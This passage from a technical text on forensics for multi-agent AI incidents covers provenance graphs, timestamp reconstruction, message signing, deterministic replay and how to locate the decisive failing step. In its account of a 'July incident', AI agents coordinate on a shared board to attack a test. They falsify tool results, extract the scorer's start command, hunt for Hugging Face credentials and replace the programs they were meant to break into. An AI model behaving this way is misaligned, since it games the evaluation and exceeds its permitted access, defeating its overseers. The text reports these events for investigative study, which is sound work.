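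| Exposure | exact model input | P's input contained the summary, without R's warning |
| Uptake | reasoning that refers to the message, or an action that repeats something specific to it | P's order calls both tables unused, as the summary did |
| Dependence | reruns with the message changed or removed | unknown |

The best evidence that an agent relied on a message is a detail it could hardly have got anywhere else. R called only `orders_old` "unused", but the summary applied the word to both tables, and so did P's order. This suggests that P was relying on the summary's wording rather than a memory of the original.

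Resemblance alone is weaker evidence, because agents that run on the same model and face the same problem often have the same idea. Wijk and colleagues describe how this happened with mailboxes on the message board. On the evening of July 9, an agent created a folder where others could leave it messages, but nobody did. About five hours later, a second agent created a similar folder. In its reasoning, the second agent referred to introducing a new convention, and the researchers believe it had invented the mailbox independently. The earliest clear case of copying that their search found came later, when another agent inspected someone's inbox about seven minutes after it appeared, called it a new convention and made its own. An investigator who had only the folder names and dates would probably have traced all the later mailboxes back to the first.

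Uptake does not establish dependence either, because an agent might thank another for a suggestion it was about to carry out anyway. A message can also shift an agent's choice without appearing in its reasoning, so the absence of visible uptake does not rule out dependence.

### A provenance graph of the missing table

A provenance graph shows where each piece of information came from. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines a standard vocabulary for these graphs. An entity is a thing, such as a message or a file. An activity happens over a period of time and acts on or with entities. An agent is whatever bears responsibility for an activity or for an entity's existence. It could be a person, a company or a program, so the term is broader here than in "AI agent".

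Lines between these items express relations such as "used", "was generated by", "was derived from" and "was attributed to". The database incident then looks like this:

| Entity | Generated by this activity | Which used | Derived from | Attributed to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R's report | R's model call | database statistics | database statistics | R |
| Summary | compaction | P's history, including R's report | R's report and other items | P |
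| P's order | P's model call | summary, instructions, three later items | summary | P |
| E's two commands | E's model calls | P's order | P's order | E |

Each line runs from a result to its sources, so an investigator can start with the deletion and work backwards, comparing the text at both ends of each line. The warning is in R's report but missing from the summary, so it was lost during compaction.

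This works only if the summary has its own node. A graph that treated the compaction as a detail of P's history would connect P's order directly to R's report and would not show the loss.

The standard distinguishes "used" from "was derived from". If an activity used one entity and generated another, the second was derived from the first only if the first affected it. For an agent, a "used" line records that the model received an item, and an investigator can draw it mechanically from the model input. A "was derived from" line needs evidence that the item affected the output. P's model call also used three later items of history, but nothing in the order seems to come from them.

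Attribution involves judgement too. The table attributes the summary to P because a model wrote it as part of P's work. An investigator could equally attribute it to the developers who wrote the instruction to compact the history, and someone deciding what to repair might prefer that. A graph that includes both such judgements and recorded facts should mark which are which.

### Messages without recipients

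R's report had one recipient, so its path was easy to trace. Messages on the July board had no fixed recipients, so the investigators had to reconstruct the links between messages from what each agent had read.

Lamport's happened-before relation does little to narrow down which messages influenced an agent here. If listing the board counts as receiving every entry on it, then almost every message posted by then happened before the reader's next action. With about 63,000 messages and 1,200 agents, there are about 76 million possible pairs of message and reader.

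Knowing which messages an agent saw narrows this down, but that is harder to establish than with direct messages. On the evening of July 9, one agent mentioned that the main listing had reached 14 megabytes. At 200 bytes per entry, that would be about 70,000 entries, most of them probably fragments of files. At four bytes per token, it would be about 3.5 million tokens, probably more than the model could take in at once. Agents would have had to search the listing or cut it short, so what they saw depended on the exact command they ran and how the entries were sorted. Wijk and colleagues think that agents began their messages with "zz" because the usual tool listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, which put such messages at the top.

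An agent might use one of the thousands of entries on its screen. To identify the messages that agents used, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol pick out from each stretch of transcript the five most important messages the agent wrote and the ten most important it read. A read counted only if the agent engaged with the message non-trivially. They then matched reads with writes using identifiers in the text and obtained a database of about 110,000 seemingly distinct messages.

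That is more than the number of messages on the board. Some messages appear twice because the matching failed, and the researchers suspect that many more are attempts that never reached the board, for instance because the text was too long. They still consider the database reasonably representative of the traffic.

In the terms used here, the database records uptake. This was sensible, because a complete record of exposure would have included every entry in every listing, but it leaves out messages that an agent saw and ignored. To find out whether an agent had seen a warning before it went ahead, an investigator would have to check the listing in the transcript.

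The model also rated each read from 1 to 5, according to how much it changed what the reader did. In some charts, the researchers squared these ratings, so that a read rated 5 counted as much as 25 reads rated 1. By this measure, the most important post was a bundle of code, shared at about 17:00 on July 9, for replacing the programs that agents were supposed to break into. The ratings are a model's impressions from single runs. They don't measure dependence, because nobody tested what the readers would have done without the message.

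Sometimes the absence of a message influenced what an agent did. One agent proposed a fairly risky step on the board, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when none did. A provenance graph has no obvious way to represent the missing veto. It can include the proposal and the agent's last look at the board, when it showed no objections. To judge whether the silence meant anything, an investigator would also need to know whether any other agent read the proposal in those 40 seconds.

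### Rebuilding the missing times

The researchers could not answer that question precisely from the July transcripts, which gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told the researchers that it could not reconstruct those with the time and computing power available.

The researchers estimated the times of transcript entries from moments when an agent had learned the real time, for example by running the `date` command or receiving a fresh response from a web server. They assumed that all entries between two such moments took equally long. If an agent saw 10:00 at entry 100 and 10:10 at entry 140, entry 110 is a quarter of the way between them, so its estimated time is 10:02:30.

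The assumption fails when one step takes much longer than the others. If the agent had spent the first nine of those ten minutes waiting for a single command, entry 110 would have occurred at about 10:09:14, nearly seven minutes after its estimated time. For entries before the first known time or after the last, the researchers extended the trend if at least four nearby times fitted a straight line well. Otherwise, they relied on the approximate start or end of the run.

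To test the method, they hid one known time, estimated it from its neighbours and compared the two. Over about 139,000 checks, the median error was about 12 seconds. Nine in ten estimates were within about a minute and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off.

This test overstates the method's accuracy. Agents tended to see the time repeatedly over short periods, so most hidden times were close to a known one. The test also required a known time on each side, so it gives little evidence about accuracy in long stretches without one or at the beginnings and ends of runs. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that some estimates in those places may be wrong by hours.

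In a second, smaller test, OpenAI retrieved the exact times of 20 actions. The researchers' figures were right to within a few seconds for the ten actions where an agent had seen the time, and to within a few minutes for the ten in between. Those last ten are a small sample, but they are a better guide to the accuracy of a typical estimate than the 139,000 checks.

Errors of a few minutes in estimated times hardly affect a chart of activity per hour, but they matter much more when deciding which of two agents had an idea first. On July 9 an agent announced a way to falsify tool results, and others soon copied it. At least three agents seem to have managed something similar somewhat earlier. Those agents may not have publicised their methods well, but Wijk and colleagues also think the estimated times could be wrong. One apparent case predated the message board, and they think it was probably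 an error.

Lamport's rules can help to correct such estimates. The server recorded when each board entry was created, and an agent cannot have read an entry before then, so any estimate that puts the read earlier is wrong. An agent's reply to the entry sets the latest possible time for the read. An investigator could use these limits to correct the order of two actions even where no agent had checked a clock.

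### Following assignments from agent to agent

Assignments are among the easier messages to follow because they usually name the agent that should do the work, and that agent often acknowledges them. Agents that took on work from the second PHASEONE agent, the coordinator, often passed parts of it to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, the researchers found that nine had received an assignment that originated with the coordinator, directly or through intermediaries.

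The 95% confidence interval for nine out of 30 is about 15% to 49%, so the coordinator's reach was considerable but not precisely known. Agents that received assignments also did not necessarily depend on them. Many agents were already pursuing the same projects before the coordinator began assigning work, and some would presumably have continued without it.

In one project, such a path started before the first assignment. On July 9 an agent proposed an experiment to find out how the test scored submissions. Several others tried it that morning with modest results, and interest faded. The coordinator later read their reports, put new agents in charge and told them to recruit volunteers near the end of their runs. One recruit, with help from at least half a dozen other agents, sent back part of the command that started the scorer. By then, the agent that had proposed the experiment had abandoned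 its own version as too risky. Someone who searched only for assignments would have traced the result to the coordinator and missed the agent that proposed the experiment.

Some links have very little evidence behind them. On July 9, the agent that started the main board suggested looking for Hugging Face credentials, and a different agent found working ones the next day. Wijk and colleagues think a third agent, MARB051, had probably passed the task on, because the finder's reasoning mentions an urgent need to report to "MARB". They added this detail after leaving OpenAI's offices, so they could not look for the assignment itself. The inference is reasonable, but whoever draws the graph should distinguish it from a link that someone has checked in both transcripts.

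Assignments also explain only some of what agents did. The researchers labelled why each of 100 sampled agents joined the attack, and only 25 had an assignment or an agreed division of labour among their reasons. These rough labels suggest that most agents joined without an order from anyone. A chart of who gave orders to whom would therefore miss much of the influence that led to the attack.

### What a name on the board proves

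Every path drawn so far depends on each name referring to one agent. The July agents usually named themselves after their tasks, so agents with the same task often had nearly identical names. For example, the agents that exchanged messages through one early mailbox called themselves 23619B, 23619E and 23619F.

The software that runs an agent can assign identifiers more reliably. Gruber and Hilgert describe how OpenClaw gives each conversation a readable key for routing messages and a separate unique identifier. Each run within the conversation also gets its own identifier. An investigator can then tell two agents apart even if both use the same name in their messages.

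At about 07:00 on July 13, an agent announced that it had accidentally posted on the board as another agent and triggered an action it had not intended. A different agent worried that someone might be impersonating others deliberately, since anyone could post under any name.

In response, agents began to sign their messages with Ed25519, a standard digital signature method. An agent creates two matching keys, keeps one private and posts the other next to its name. It uses the private key to compute a signature for each message, and anyone can check it with the posted key. The agent CDA23 posted the first key at 07:33. Within two and a half hours, 19 agents had posted keys, and by the end of the day they had signed 429 messages. One agent decided to sign only important approvals and acknowledgements.

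A valid signature shows that the signer had the private key that matches the posted public key. If twenty messages under one name have valid signatures from the same key, an investigator can treat them as coming from the same source, unless someone copied the key. This helps the investigator follow a conversation because it rules out accidental impersonation of the kind that prompted the scheme.

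A signature does not show who the signer is, or which run, model or task was behind the name. Nothing outside the board confirmed who owned the first key, so an impostor could have posted its own key under the name CDA23 and then signed everything correctly. The researchers never located the agent that had set up the scheme, so they could check its signatures but not read its reasoning.

A signature also doesn't show whether the reader checked it. Some agents verified signatures and said so. At least one seems to have trusted a signed message without checking, then described its action as authorised by the signature. That agent might have acted on a forged signature too.

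A harness could sign each outgoing message with a key that the agent cannot read and that the company has registered to a particular run. Investigators could then trace the message to that run's transcript more reliably, whatever the agent called itself. The signature would still not identify who had the idea, since the harness would also sign text that the agent had copied from the board.

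## Replay, and why a second run differs from the first

Once investigators know what each agent read and did, they often want to run the incident again. Engineers call this replay, but they use the word for several things. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) uses "replay" to mean running an agent again under stated conditions and comparing the results. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's recorder, NovaFabric, has five replay modes, three of which only read the record. Its "exact" mode reports whether a run meets the conditions for an exact repeat, but doesn't repeat the run.

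### Four kinds of replay

It helps to separate four activities by what actually runs.

| Kind of replay | What runs | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing the record | nothing | What did the agents receive and do? |
| Recorded replay | the harness, with model and tool outputs served from the record | How did the harness handle those outputs? |
| Live rerun | the harness and the model, usually with live tools | How often would the agents do the same again? |
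| Counterfactual rerun | everything after a restored point, with one thing changed | Would the change have made a difference? |

In the database incident, viewing P's exact input is enough to show that R's warning was missing. In a recorded replay, the harness would request a summary of P's history, receive the recorded one, add it to P's next input and pass P's recorded order to E. This could expose a fault in the harness, such as sending the order to the wrong agent. It could not show why the model's summary listed both tables as unused, because no model runs during the replay.

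A live rerun would show whether P's order was typical, as it would be if P named both tables in 19 of 20 fresh calls with the same input. A counterfactual rerun would put the warning back into the summary and repeat the 20 calls. Investigators usually look for causes this way. Both reruns produce evidence about what the agents tend to do, but neither observes the original event again. Seyedkazemi Ardebili calls re-running a prompt a month later "a new experiment".

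### Why a model answers the same input differently

The most familiar reason a second run differs is sampling. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program that runs the model normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. If P's model had an 80% chance of naming both tables and a 20% chance of asking R to check first, one rerun in five would go differently because of sampling alone. A fixed seed makes the random draws repeatable, while a temperature of zero removes them because the program always takes the likeliest token.

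Neither setting is usually enough, because computers round numbers as they add them, so the result can depend on the order of addition. A forum summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives this example:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1.

In the first sum, 0.1 is too small to change 10²⁰ at the computer's precision, so it disappears. The differences inside a model are normally much smaller, but they matter when two tokens are nearly tied. Suppose P has written "orders_old" and the model scores a comma at 14.2031 and a full stop at 14.2030. A change in the fourth decimal place could decide whether P goes on to name the second table.

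Horace He and colleagues argued in September 2025 on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines, that the order of additions changes mainly because the batch size changes. The batch size is the number of requests that a server handles together. A kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on a chip, may split its sums differently for different batch sizes. A user can't control how many other people send requests at the same moment. Many engineers had blamed GPUs, the chips that run most models, because a GPU does many additions at once and may finish them in any order. The group rejected this explanation, pointing out that the same matrix multiplication, run twice on a GPU, normally gives exactly the same result. Willison (2025), who had believed the older explanation himself, quotes their point that servers without GPUs have this problem too.

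LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a test in which the model Qwen3-8B received the same prompt 50 times in batches of varying size. With ordinary kernels, it gave three or four different outputs, depending on the software. In a harder test with randomly mixed batches, one prompt produced 18 different outputs. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that varying only the server load changed a model's answers to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems (2.5%), even though the program always chose the most likely token.

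Xin and colleagues also point out that kernels group their sums differently for text the model has just generated than for text it receives as input. An investigator who fed the first half of P's order back to the model and let it continue would therefore run a slightly different calculation.

Many large models have another step where a tiny difference can grow. In a "mixture of experts", a router sends each token through a few of the model's many subnetworks, called experts. If two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one the router chooses, and the token then passes through different weights. *Your Agent Failed in Prod. Good Luck Reproducing It*, a talk by the Microsoft engineers Chawla and Koul, lists this design among the reasons why failures disappear on a second run. How much it contributes is unclear. A router that receives identical numbers should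 make identical choices, and Xin and colleagues got repeatable output from a mixture-of-experts model once they fixed the order of addition. However, some designs limit how many tokens each expert accepts from a batch, so other users' text can affect the routing directly.

### Changes around the model

A live rerun is also possible only if the same model is still available. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) sent all their requests to a hosted model named `deepseek-v4-flash`, at temperature zero. They had no record of which revision of the model answered, so nobody could be sure of rerunning the same one. If a provider withdraws a model, as OpenAI did with its research model after the July incident, outsiders cannot do a live rerun at all.

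Even the recorded settings may be wrong. Khatchadourian's logs recorded a temperature of zero for Anthropic's models, but the requests had not included a temperature, so those models ran at the provider's default. He recommends recording what the program sent as well as what the experimenter asked for.

Tools can also return different results during a replay. In one run that Luan and colleagues recorded, an agent fetched data from Wikipedia. During the replay, the live part of the run received an error for too many requests instead. An agent might respond sensibly to that error, but investigators would learn little about the original failure from its response.

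With several agents, timing matters too. In the database incident, the harness compacted P's history 35 seconds before P wrote its order. If P's history had grown slightly more slowly, R's warning would still have been in P's input. A rerun could therefore avoid the failure because one web page loaded late. The July incident would be even harder to repeat, because what each agent read depended on when hundreds of others had posted.

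The combined effect can be large. Luan and colleagues took 54 runs in which a group of agents had successfully completed a web task, and ran each task three more times with the same configuration. Of these 162 reruns, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 tasks failed at least once. A single successful rerun is therefore weak evidence that someone has fixed a fault.

### How small differences add up

Suppose that each model call has a 99% chance of giving the same reply when it receives the same input. A whole run repeats exactly only if every call does:

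- for 100 calls, 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, or 37%
- for 500 calls, 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007, or 0.7%.

With 99.9% agreement per call, the 500-call run would repeat in full about 61% of the time. For it to repeat in full half the time, agreement per call would have to be about 99.86%. If R, P and E each made 100 calls with 99% agreement per call, all three transcripts would match the originals in about 5% of reruns.

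The calculation assumes that calls are independent, which is only roughly true, since some inputs leave the model one clear best answer and others leave several close candidates. It also counts any difference in wording as a failure to repeat, though many such differences don't matter. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, cite two studies in which repeated runs took different paths early on without necessarily reaching different results, and suggest asking which differences survive into later steps. For most investigations, that is a better question than whether every word is the same. But an investigator who wants to restore the exact state before P's 300th call can't expect to do so by rerunning the system from the start.

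### Making inference repeatable

One response is to remove the randomness from the model's calculations. A batch-invariant kernel gives a request the same result whatever else is in the batch. *CoRun* (2026) extends this definition to the request's position, so the result must also be the same whether the request comes first or last. He et al. achieved batch invariance with kernels that always add numbers in the same order, for example by splitting long sums into pieces of a fixed size.

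The new kernels are slower, because ordinary kernels use whichever split is fastest for the current load. A second forum post on *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes an early test in which the new kernels took 42 seconds for a task that had taken 26, about 62% longer. LMSYS, the organisation behind the model-serving program SGLang, built on this work and reported an average slowdown of 34% for an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU.

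Later measurements were less encouraging for busy servers and larger models. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a test in which only one of 11 requests needed a repeatable answer, but all 11 had to use the slower kernels, and total throughput fell by 56%. Xin and colleagues tested two larger models, each spread over four GPUs. The repeatable mode took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long per token in SGLang, and 2.8 to 10.3 times as long in vLLM, another widely used serving program.

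These slowdowns may soon matter less. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the batch shape fixed so that ordinary kernels always do the same calculation, and it takes only 5.4% to 6.9% longer than standard vLLM. Xin and colleagues keep the fast kernels but stop the server from choosing between them according to the load. With settings tuned for each load, their method takes 4% to 17% longer than the standard setup. Both results date from November 2026, so few companies probably use these methods yet.

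The standard programs vLLM and SGLang already offer repeatable inference, but operators have to switch it on. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes a beta feature that works on recent NVIDIA chips and some from AMD and Intel. Its developers have tested it on several dozen models, including mixture-of-experts models from DeepSeek and Qwen. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a similar mode that also works with random sampling. Each seed always gives the same reply, so an investigator can vary the seed to get different replies and repeat any of them. A company that uses a hosted model depends on its provider to switch on either feature.

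For an investigation, the main drawback is that the feature must have been on during the incident. If P's original call ran with ordinary kernels, switching to repeatable ones afterwards will give the same answer every time, but it may not be the answer P gave. The guarantee is also tied to a particular setup, which for Xin and colleagues is one combination of model, software build, chips and settings. A different combination may round differently.

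A repeatable answer can also mislead an investigator into thinking the input made the order inevitable. Even if P's model always named both tables with seed 42, runs with 50 other seeds might show that P would usually have asked R first.

### Record and replay, step by step

Recorded replay works even if the model would give a different output on a second run. Its best-known predecessor is probably rr, a debugger for ordinary Linux programs. *Themis* (2026) applies the same principle to testing file systems and explains how such tools work. They record every input that could vary, such as data from outside the program, then restart the program from the same state and feed it the same inputs. The program has to do the same thing again because the recording fixes everything that could vary.

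In an agent system, nearly all the variation comes from model replies and tool results. Luan and colleagues built a tool called SymTrace that replays them as follows:

1. During the original run, the recorder saves each request that the harness sends to a model or tool, the reply, and the request's place in the sequence.
2. Later, the investigator starts the same harness with the same task, settings and initial state.
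3. Whenever the harness sends a request, the replay tool intercepts it and compares it with the next request in the record.
4. If they match, the tool returns the recorded reply and the harness carries on.
5. If they don't match, the tool stops and reports where the replay departed from the record.

For a counterfactual rerun, SymTrace uses recorded replies up to a chosen point, then makes the change being tested and runs everything after it live.

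Other tools differ mainly in where they intercept requests and how they match them. *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) places a program between the agent and the network, so developers don't have to change the agent's code. Mudasiru reports perfect fidelity in 250 replays of five workloads. This would be expected if the program caught every outside input, so the result mainly shows that it did so for those five workloads. A program on the network can't catch inputs that never cross the network, such as the time on the machine's own clock.

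*The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that can find such gaps. The system stores each model reply under a hash of the complete request, including the instructions and tool descriptions. In strict mode, the replay fails if part of the agent's code reads the clock, and the system names the event responsible. Permissive mode lets the replay continue. Strict mode is better for an investigation, because a replay that silently continues after a mismatch may match a recorded reply to a request that didn't produce it.

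### Four conditions for a valid replay

Luan and colleagues list four conditions that a replay must meet. The examples in the right-hand column apply them to the database incident.

| Condition | How a replay could fail it |
|---|---|
| The task, starting state, code and settings are the same | a developer has since changed the instruction for compaction |
| Given the same state and replies, the harness always takes the same next step | the harness puts waiting messages in a random order |
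| The record includes every model reply, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affected the run | nobody logged the compaction as a model call |
| The tool checks each request before it returns a recorded reply, and checks the replayed steps against the record | the tool hands out replies in order, so P's order comes back as the summary |

Meeting all four reproduces what the agents saw and in what order, but not their effects on the world. When E's `DROP TABLE` command comes up in a replay, the tool returns the recorded "ok" and deletes nothing. This makes replay safe, but it causes a problem if the investigator lets E continue live from that point, because E would find both tables still there. Luan and colleagues therefore require either that the live part doesn't depend on such a change or that someone first restores the outside system to the right state. *Proof of Execution*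 (2026) similarly claims only that replay is consistent under the recorded conditions, since the outside world may have changed.

Luan and colleagues tested replay on 536 failed runs by three systems of cooperating agents on web tasks. Rerunning the whole task reproduced the failure 68% of the time. Replaying the record up to the failing step and running live from there raised this to 81%. The failure recurred in all three attempts in 41% of cases with full reruns and 52% with replay.

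The replayed steps matched the record exactly in every case, so the remaining variation came from the live part or from mistakes by the language model that judged whether two failures were the same. The researchers audited 72 of its judgements and found five definite errors, all of them matches the model had missed.

Most of the replays were also very short, with 71% having only two or three steps to reuse. Replay improved the rate by about 10 percentage points in those cases, and by about 26 points when it could reuse at least nine steps. This fits the compounding calculation, since a longer recorded history removes more opportunities to diverge.

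### Replaying the missing table from the wrong input

Suppose the company kept all the messages in the database incident but did not log the compaction. To find out why P ordered both deletions, an investigator joins everything P had received into one long input and sends it to the same model ten times. The input includes R's full report, with the request to check the billing job. In all ten reruns, P asks R to do the check and deletes nothing.

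The investigator might wrongly conclude that the original order was a rare accident, or that the provider had changed the model since. Given its original input, which included the summary, P might name both tables in nine runs out of ten. The first set of reruns would be a sound experiment, but on a situation that never occurred, and it would miss the failure because the investigator left out the step that caused the loss.

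A strict recorded replay would help here, but more reruns or a perfectly repeatable model would not. If the harness had logged a hash of P's original request, the replay tool would compare it with the hash of the rebuilt request, find that they differ, and stop at this call. The investigator would then know to look at what the harness had done to P's history.

Once the compaction is in the record, the investigator has to decide whether to rerun it. To find out how P responds to this summary, the investigator should have the tool serve the recorded one. To find out how often compaction loses such warnings, the investigator should restore P's history from before 09:31:40 and let the model write new summaries. If the two tests are mixed, some new summaries might keep the warning, and a change in P's behaviour could then come from either the compaction or P's response to the summary.

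The documentation of *reeltime*, an open-source replay tool, demonstrates the tool on a similar bug. An agent reports that a file is missing from a listing that includes it. The tool shows the exact text that reached the model, which reveals that the input was truncated.

### Turning an incident into a test

After an incident, engineers usually want to know whether a proposed fix would have stopped it. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool for testing this without waiting for the model to make the same mistake again. Developers mark the places where an agent calls a model, calls a tool or chooses its next step, and Chronicle records the inputs and outputs at each one. In what Chawla and Koul call cut-point replay, the tool returns most results from the record and runs selected parts live with new code.

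Chronicle was tested on six incidents, including a wrong refund, an email sent to too many people and the deletion of a production file. In one, an agent handling a request for about $1,000 of stock sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. Chronicle replays the agent's original decision to place the order, then runs the trading tool live. The test fails with the old tool, which carries out the sale, and passes with a tool that blocks the sale because it exceeds a limit on the value of a trade. For all six incidents, the tests failed with the faulty code and passed with the fix.

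Serving every result from the record would not work here because the trading tool would never run, and the recorded sale would come back whether or not the developers had added the limit. Chawla and Koul compared the two approaches on 192 altered versions of the fixed tools, each with one small change to the code. Cut-point tests flagged 51 of them, and replay with everything recorded flagged none. Of the 141 that the cut-point tests did not flag, 110 showed no change on the recorded input that affected the safety check. The other 31 changed only details that the tests deliberately ignored, such as a status label. None of these 141 versions let the original unsafe action through.

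Recording added 23 microseconds to each step, or 0.008% of the time taken by a 300-millisecond model call. Full replay gave identical results in 20 repetitions and made no model calls.

These are good results for the mechanism, but they are weak evidence of how it would handle real incidents among agents. All six agents used simulated models with fixed replies, and each had only three steps: a model call, a tool call and another model call. There were no loops, retries or messages between agents. Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, fixes and tests together, and acknowledge that this does not measure how well the method finds faults in general. Chronicle also can't yet record tool calls that run in parallel, and it misses some changes in the order of steps.

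For the database incident, a cut-point test could serve P's recorded order and run a new version of E's database tool that refuses to delete a table in recent use. The test should run on a copy of the database, in case the new version deletes the table anyway. A change to the compaction instruction would be harder to test, because a live model would have to write the summary. The test would need many summaries, since one good one would prove little.

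### What has to match

An investigator has to decide what to compare before calling a rerun or replay faithful. Khatchadourian, of IBM, analysed 2,957 agent runs on two invented financial tasks, handling compliance alerts and correcting faulty data. Each case was run three or eight times. He compared the final decisions, which tools each agent called, and the order of the calls.

On the data task, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three runs for 84% of the cases, but called the same tools in the same order for only 26%. On compliance alerts, GPT-OSS 20B repeated its sequence of tools more often than its decision, for 92% of the cases compared with 86%.

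Sometimes two runs differ only in the order of their lookups, but sometimes the agent also takes different actions. Sonnet handled one record with a negative trade price three times, and each time the recorded decision was to quarantine it. In one run, but not the other two, it also called the tool that refers a case to a person. Comparing only the decisions would not reveal this difference.

The percentages depend partly on the number of repetitions, because more runs give more chances to see a difference. If an agent gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, three runs will all agree 73% of the time, but eight runs only 43%. The program that ran the agents also filled in a default answer when it could not find a decision in the output, so some of the apparent agreement may come from those defaults.

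Khatchadourian's protocol is a sensible response to these problems. The experimenter states what stays fixed between runs, keeps every attempt, chooses the level of comparison in advance and looks closely at the cases that differ. The richer comparisons also include the inputs and results of tool calls, but he could not make them because his logs did not consistently contain that information.

The choice of comparison matters just as much when no model runs. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, studied 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps in which agents act by writing code. They reran the agents' recorded code without calling a model. One version used the declared settings, and the other also reset the program's random number generator before every step. They replayed each run twice with each version, for 284 replays in all.

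| What had to match in both attempts | Declared settings | Generator reset before each step |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and test result | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and test result | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Test result only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

Resetting the generator seems to fix 26 cases by the strictest standard, though in 25 of the runs that failed that standard under the declared settings, the first mismatch was only in text about when a login expired. Liu and Lu ran the rest of the recorded code for those 25 cases and found that 24 ended with the right data and one did not finish. Four other cases left different data in the phone app, which the test did not detect because it checked only what the task required.

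Even the strictest standard did not cover the state of the random number generators. In one case, both versions passed every check and their databases had identical contents. Liu and Lu then added one command to each, a request to reset a password. Both versions reported success, but they stored different data because their generators had reached different points. When they set the generators to the same point, the difference disappeared.

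Another added program had a more visible effect in the same case. The agent had logged in 20 times. With the generator reset before each step, every login produced the same access token, so logging out cancelled the only token. With the declared settings, each login produced a different token, and an earlier one still worked after logout. As a result, the same code could add a song to a playlist with the declared settings but not with the resets.

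The study covers one old version of AppWorld, and a smaller check of 12 runs in a different test environment found no mismatches, so the study can't show how common such problems are. It shows why a replay can be good enough for one purpose and not another. Matching data is probably enough to confirm what an agent did to a database. But a counterfactual rerun continues from the restored point, so it can also depend on random numbers, login tokens and other hidden state that nobody compared.

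## Which step caused the harm

In the three-agent incident, the last step before the harm was E's command to delete `orders`. But E was following P's instruction, and P was relying on a summary that left out R's warning. Researchers who study failed agent runs usually look for the decisive step, the one whose correction would have prevented the failure. Their definitions of it differ, and two reasonable ones can lead to different steps in the same run.

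### Two definitions of the decisive step

In Who&When (2025), the older collection of failed runs described earlier, the decisive step is the earliest error whose correction would have turned failure into success. *StepFinder* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines this formally. Everything before step *t* stays as it was, the agent's action at *t* is replaced with a correct one, and the run continues. If the run now succeeds, *t* is a candidate, and the earliest candidate is the decisive step.

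Chen and colleagues use a different rule for TraceElephant, their collection of 220 failed runs. They define the decisive step as the first one after which every feasible continuation ends in failure. Agents can often still recover after the first mistake, so the decisive step tends to come later under this rule.

| Step | Would correcting it have saved `orders`? | Could the agents still save `orders` afterwards? |
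|---|---|---|
| R sends its report | it contains no error to correct | yes |
| P's harness compacts the history | yes | yes, if P or E checks the table again |
| P orders both deletions | yes | yes, if E checks first |
| E deletes `orders_old` | no, nothing needed that table | yes |
| E deletes `orders` | yes | no, unless someone restores a backup before billing runs |

The Who&When definition names the compaction, and the TraceElephant definition names E's second command.

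Both answers depend on a judgement that the definitions leave open. R could have prevented the harm by writing "do not delete orders" in its report, so the report might also count as a candidate under the formal version. To exclude it, the investigator has to decide that the report was good enough. With TraceElephant, the investigator has to decide which continuations are feasible. If E's developers built it to carry out instructions without question, a continuation in which E checks the table is unrealistic, and P's instruction becomes the decisive step.

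No experiment can show that every continuation fails. If an investigator continues a run 50 times and it fails every time, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 6%. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents, uses "unrecoverable" to mean only that the researchers never saw an agent recover from the error.

### Changing one thing and running again

An investigator who has a definition of what to look for still has to find out whether the harm depended on a given step. The most direct test is a counterfactual rerun. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the investigator restores the system to its state just before P wrote its order and runs the three agents from there 100 times on a copy of the database. Fifty runs use the summary as it was, and the other fifty use the same summary with R's warning put back.

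| P's input | `orders` deleted |
|---|---|
| Shortened report | 46 of 50 (92%) |
| Warning restored | 9 of 50 (18%) |

The difference is 0.92 − 0.18 = 0.74. Its margin of error at the 95% level is

1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08 / 50 + 0.18 × 0.82 / 50) ≈ 0.13,

so the interval runs from about 0.61 to 0.87. This is strong evidence that the deletion depended on the missing warning.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that anyone who claims an agent failed because of something in its history should have evidence of this kind. They also suggest controls. Restoring the warning makes the summary longer and mentions `orders` a second time, and either change might affect P. A third set of reruns could instead add a harmless sentence of the same length. If P still deleted the table about 46 times in 50, the warning's content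 would probably explain the difference between the first two sets.

The apparent source of the text also matters. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which researchers moved wrong claims, word for word, between a model's own reasoning and messages from users, tools or memory. The rate at which models explicitly corrected the claims rose by 23 to 93 percentage points. The summary in P's input looks like P's own notes, so an investigator who restored the warning as a new message from R would change both what P reads and where it appears to come from.

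The restored state needs to be checked against the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored each of 24 saved states of a test environment five times. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases, and in 20 when the simulated tools failed more often. They differed because the snapshot had omitted the position of a random number generator.

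Editing an agent's history measures only the effect of what the agent read. If the original mistake had already changed files or deleted data, the corrected history would not match their current state. To measure the mistake's whole effect, the investigator has to restore the system to a point before it happened.

### From a difference to a probability

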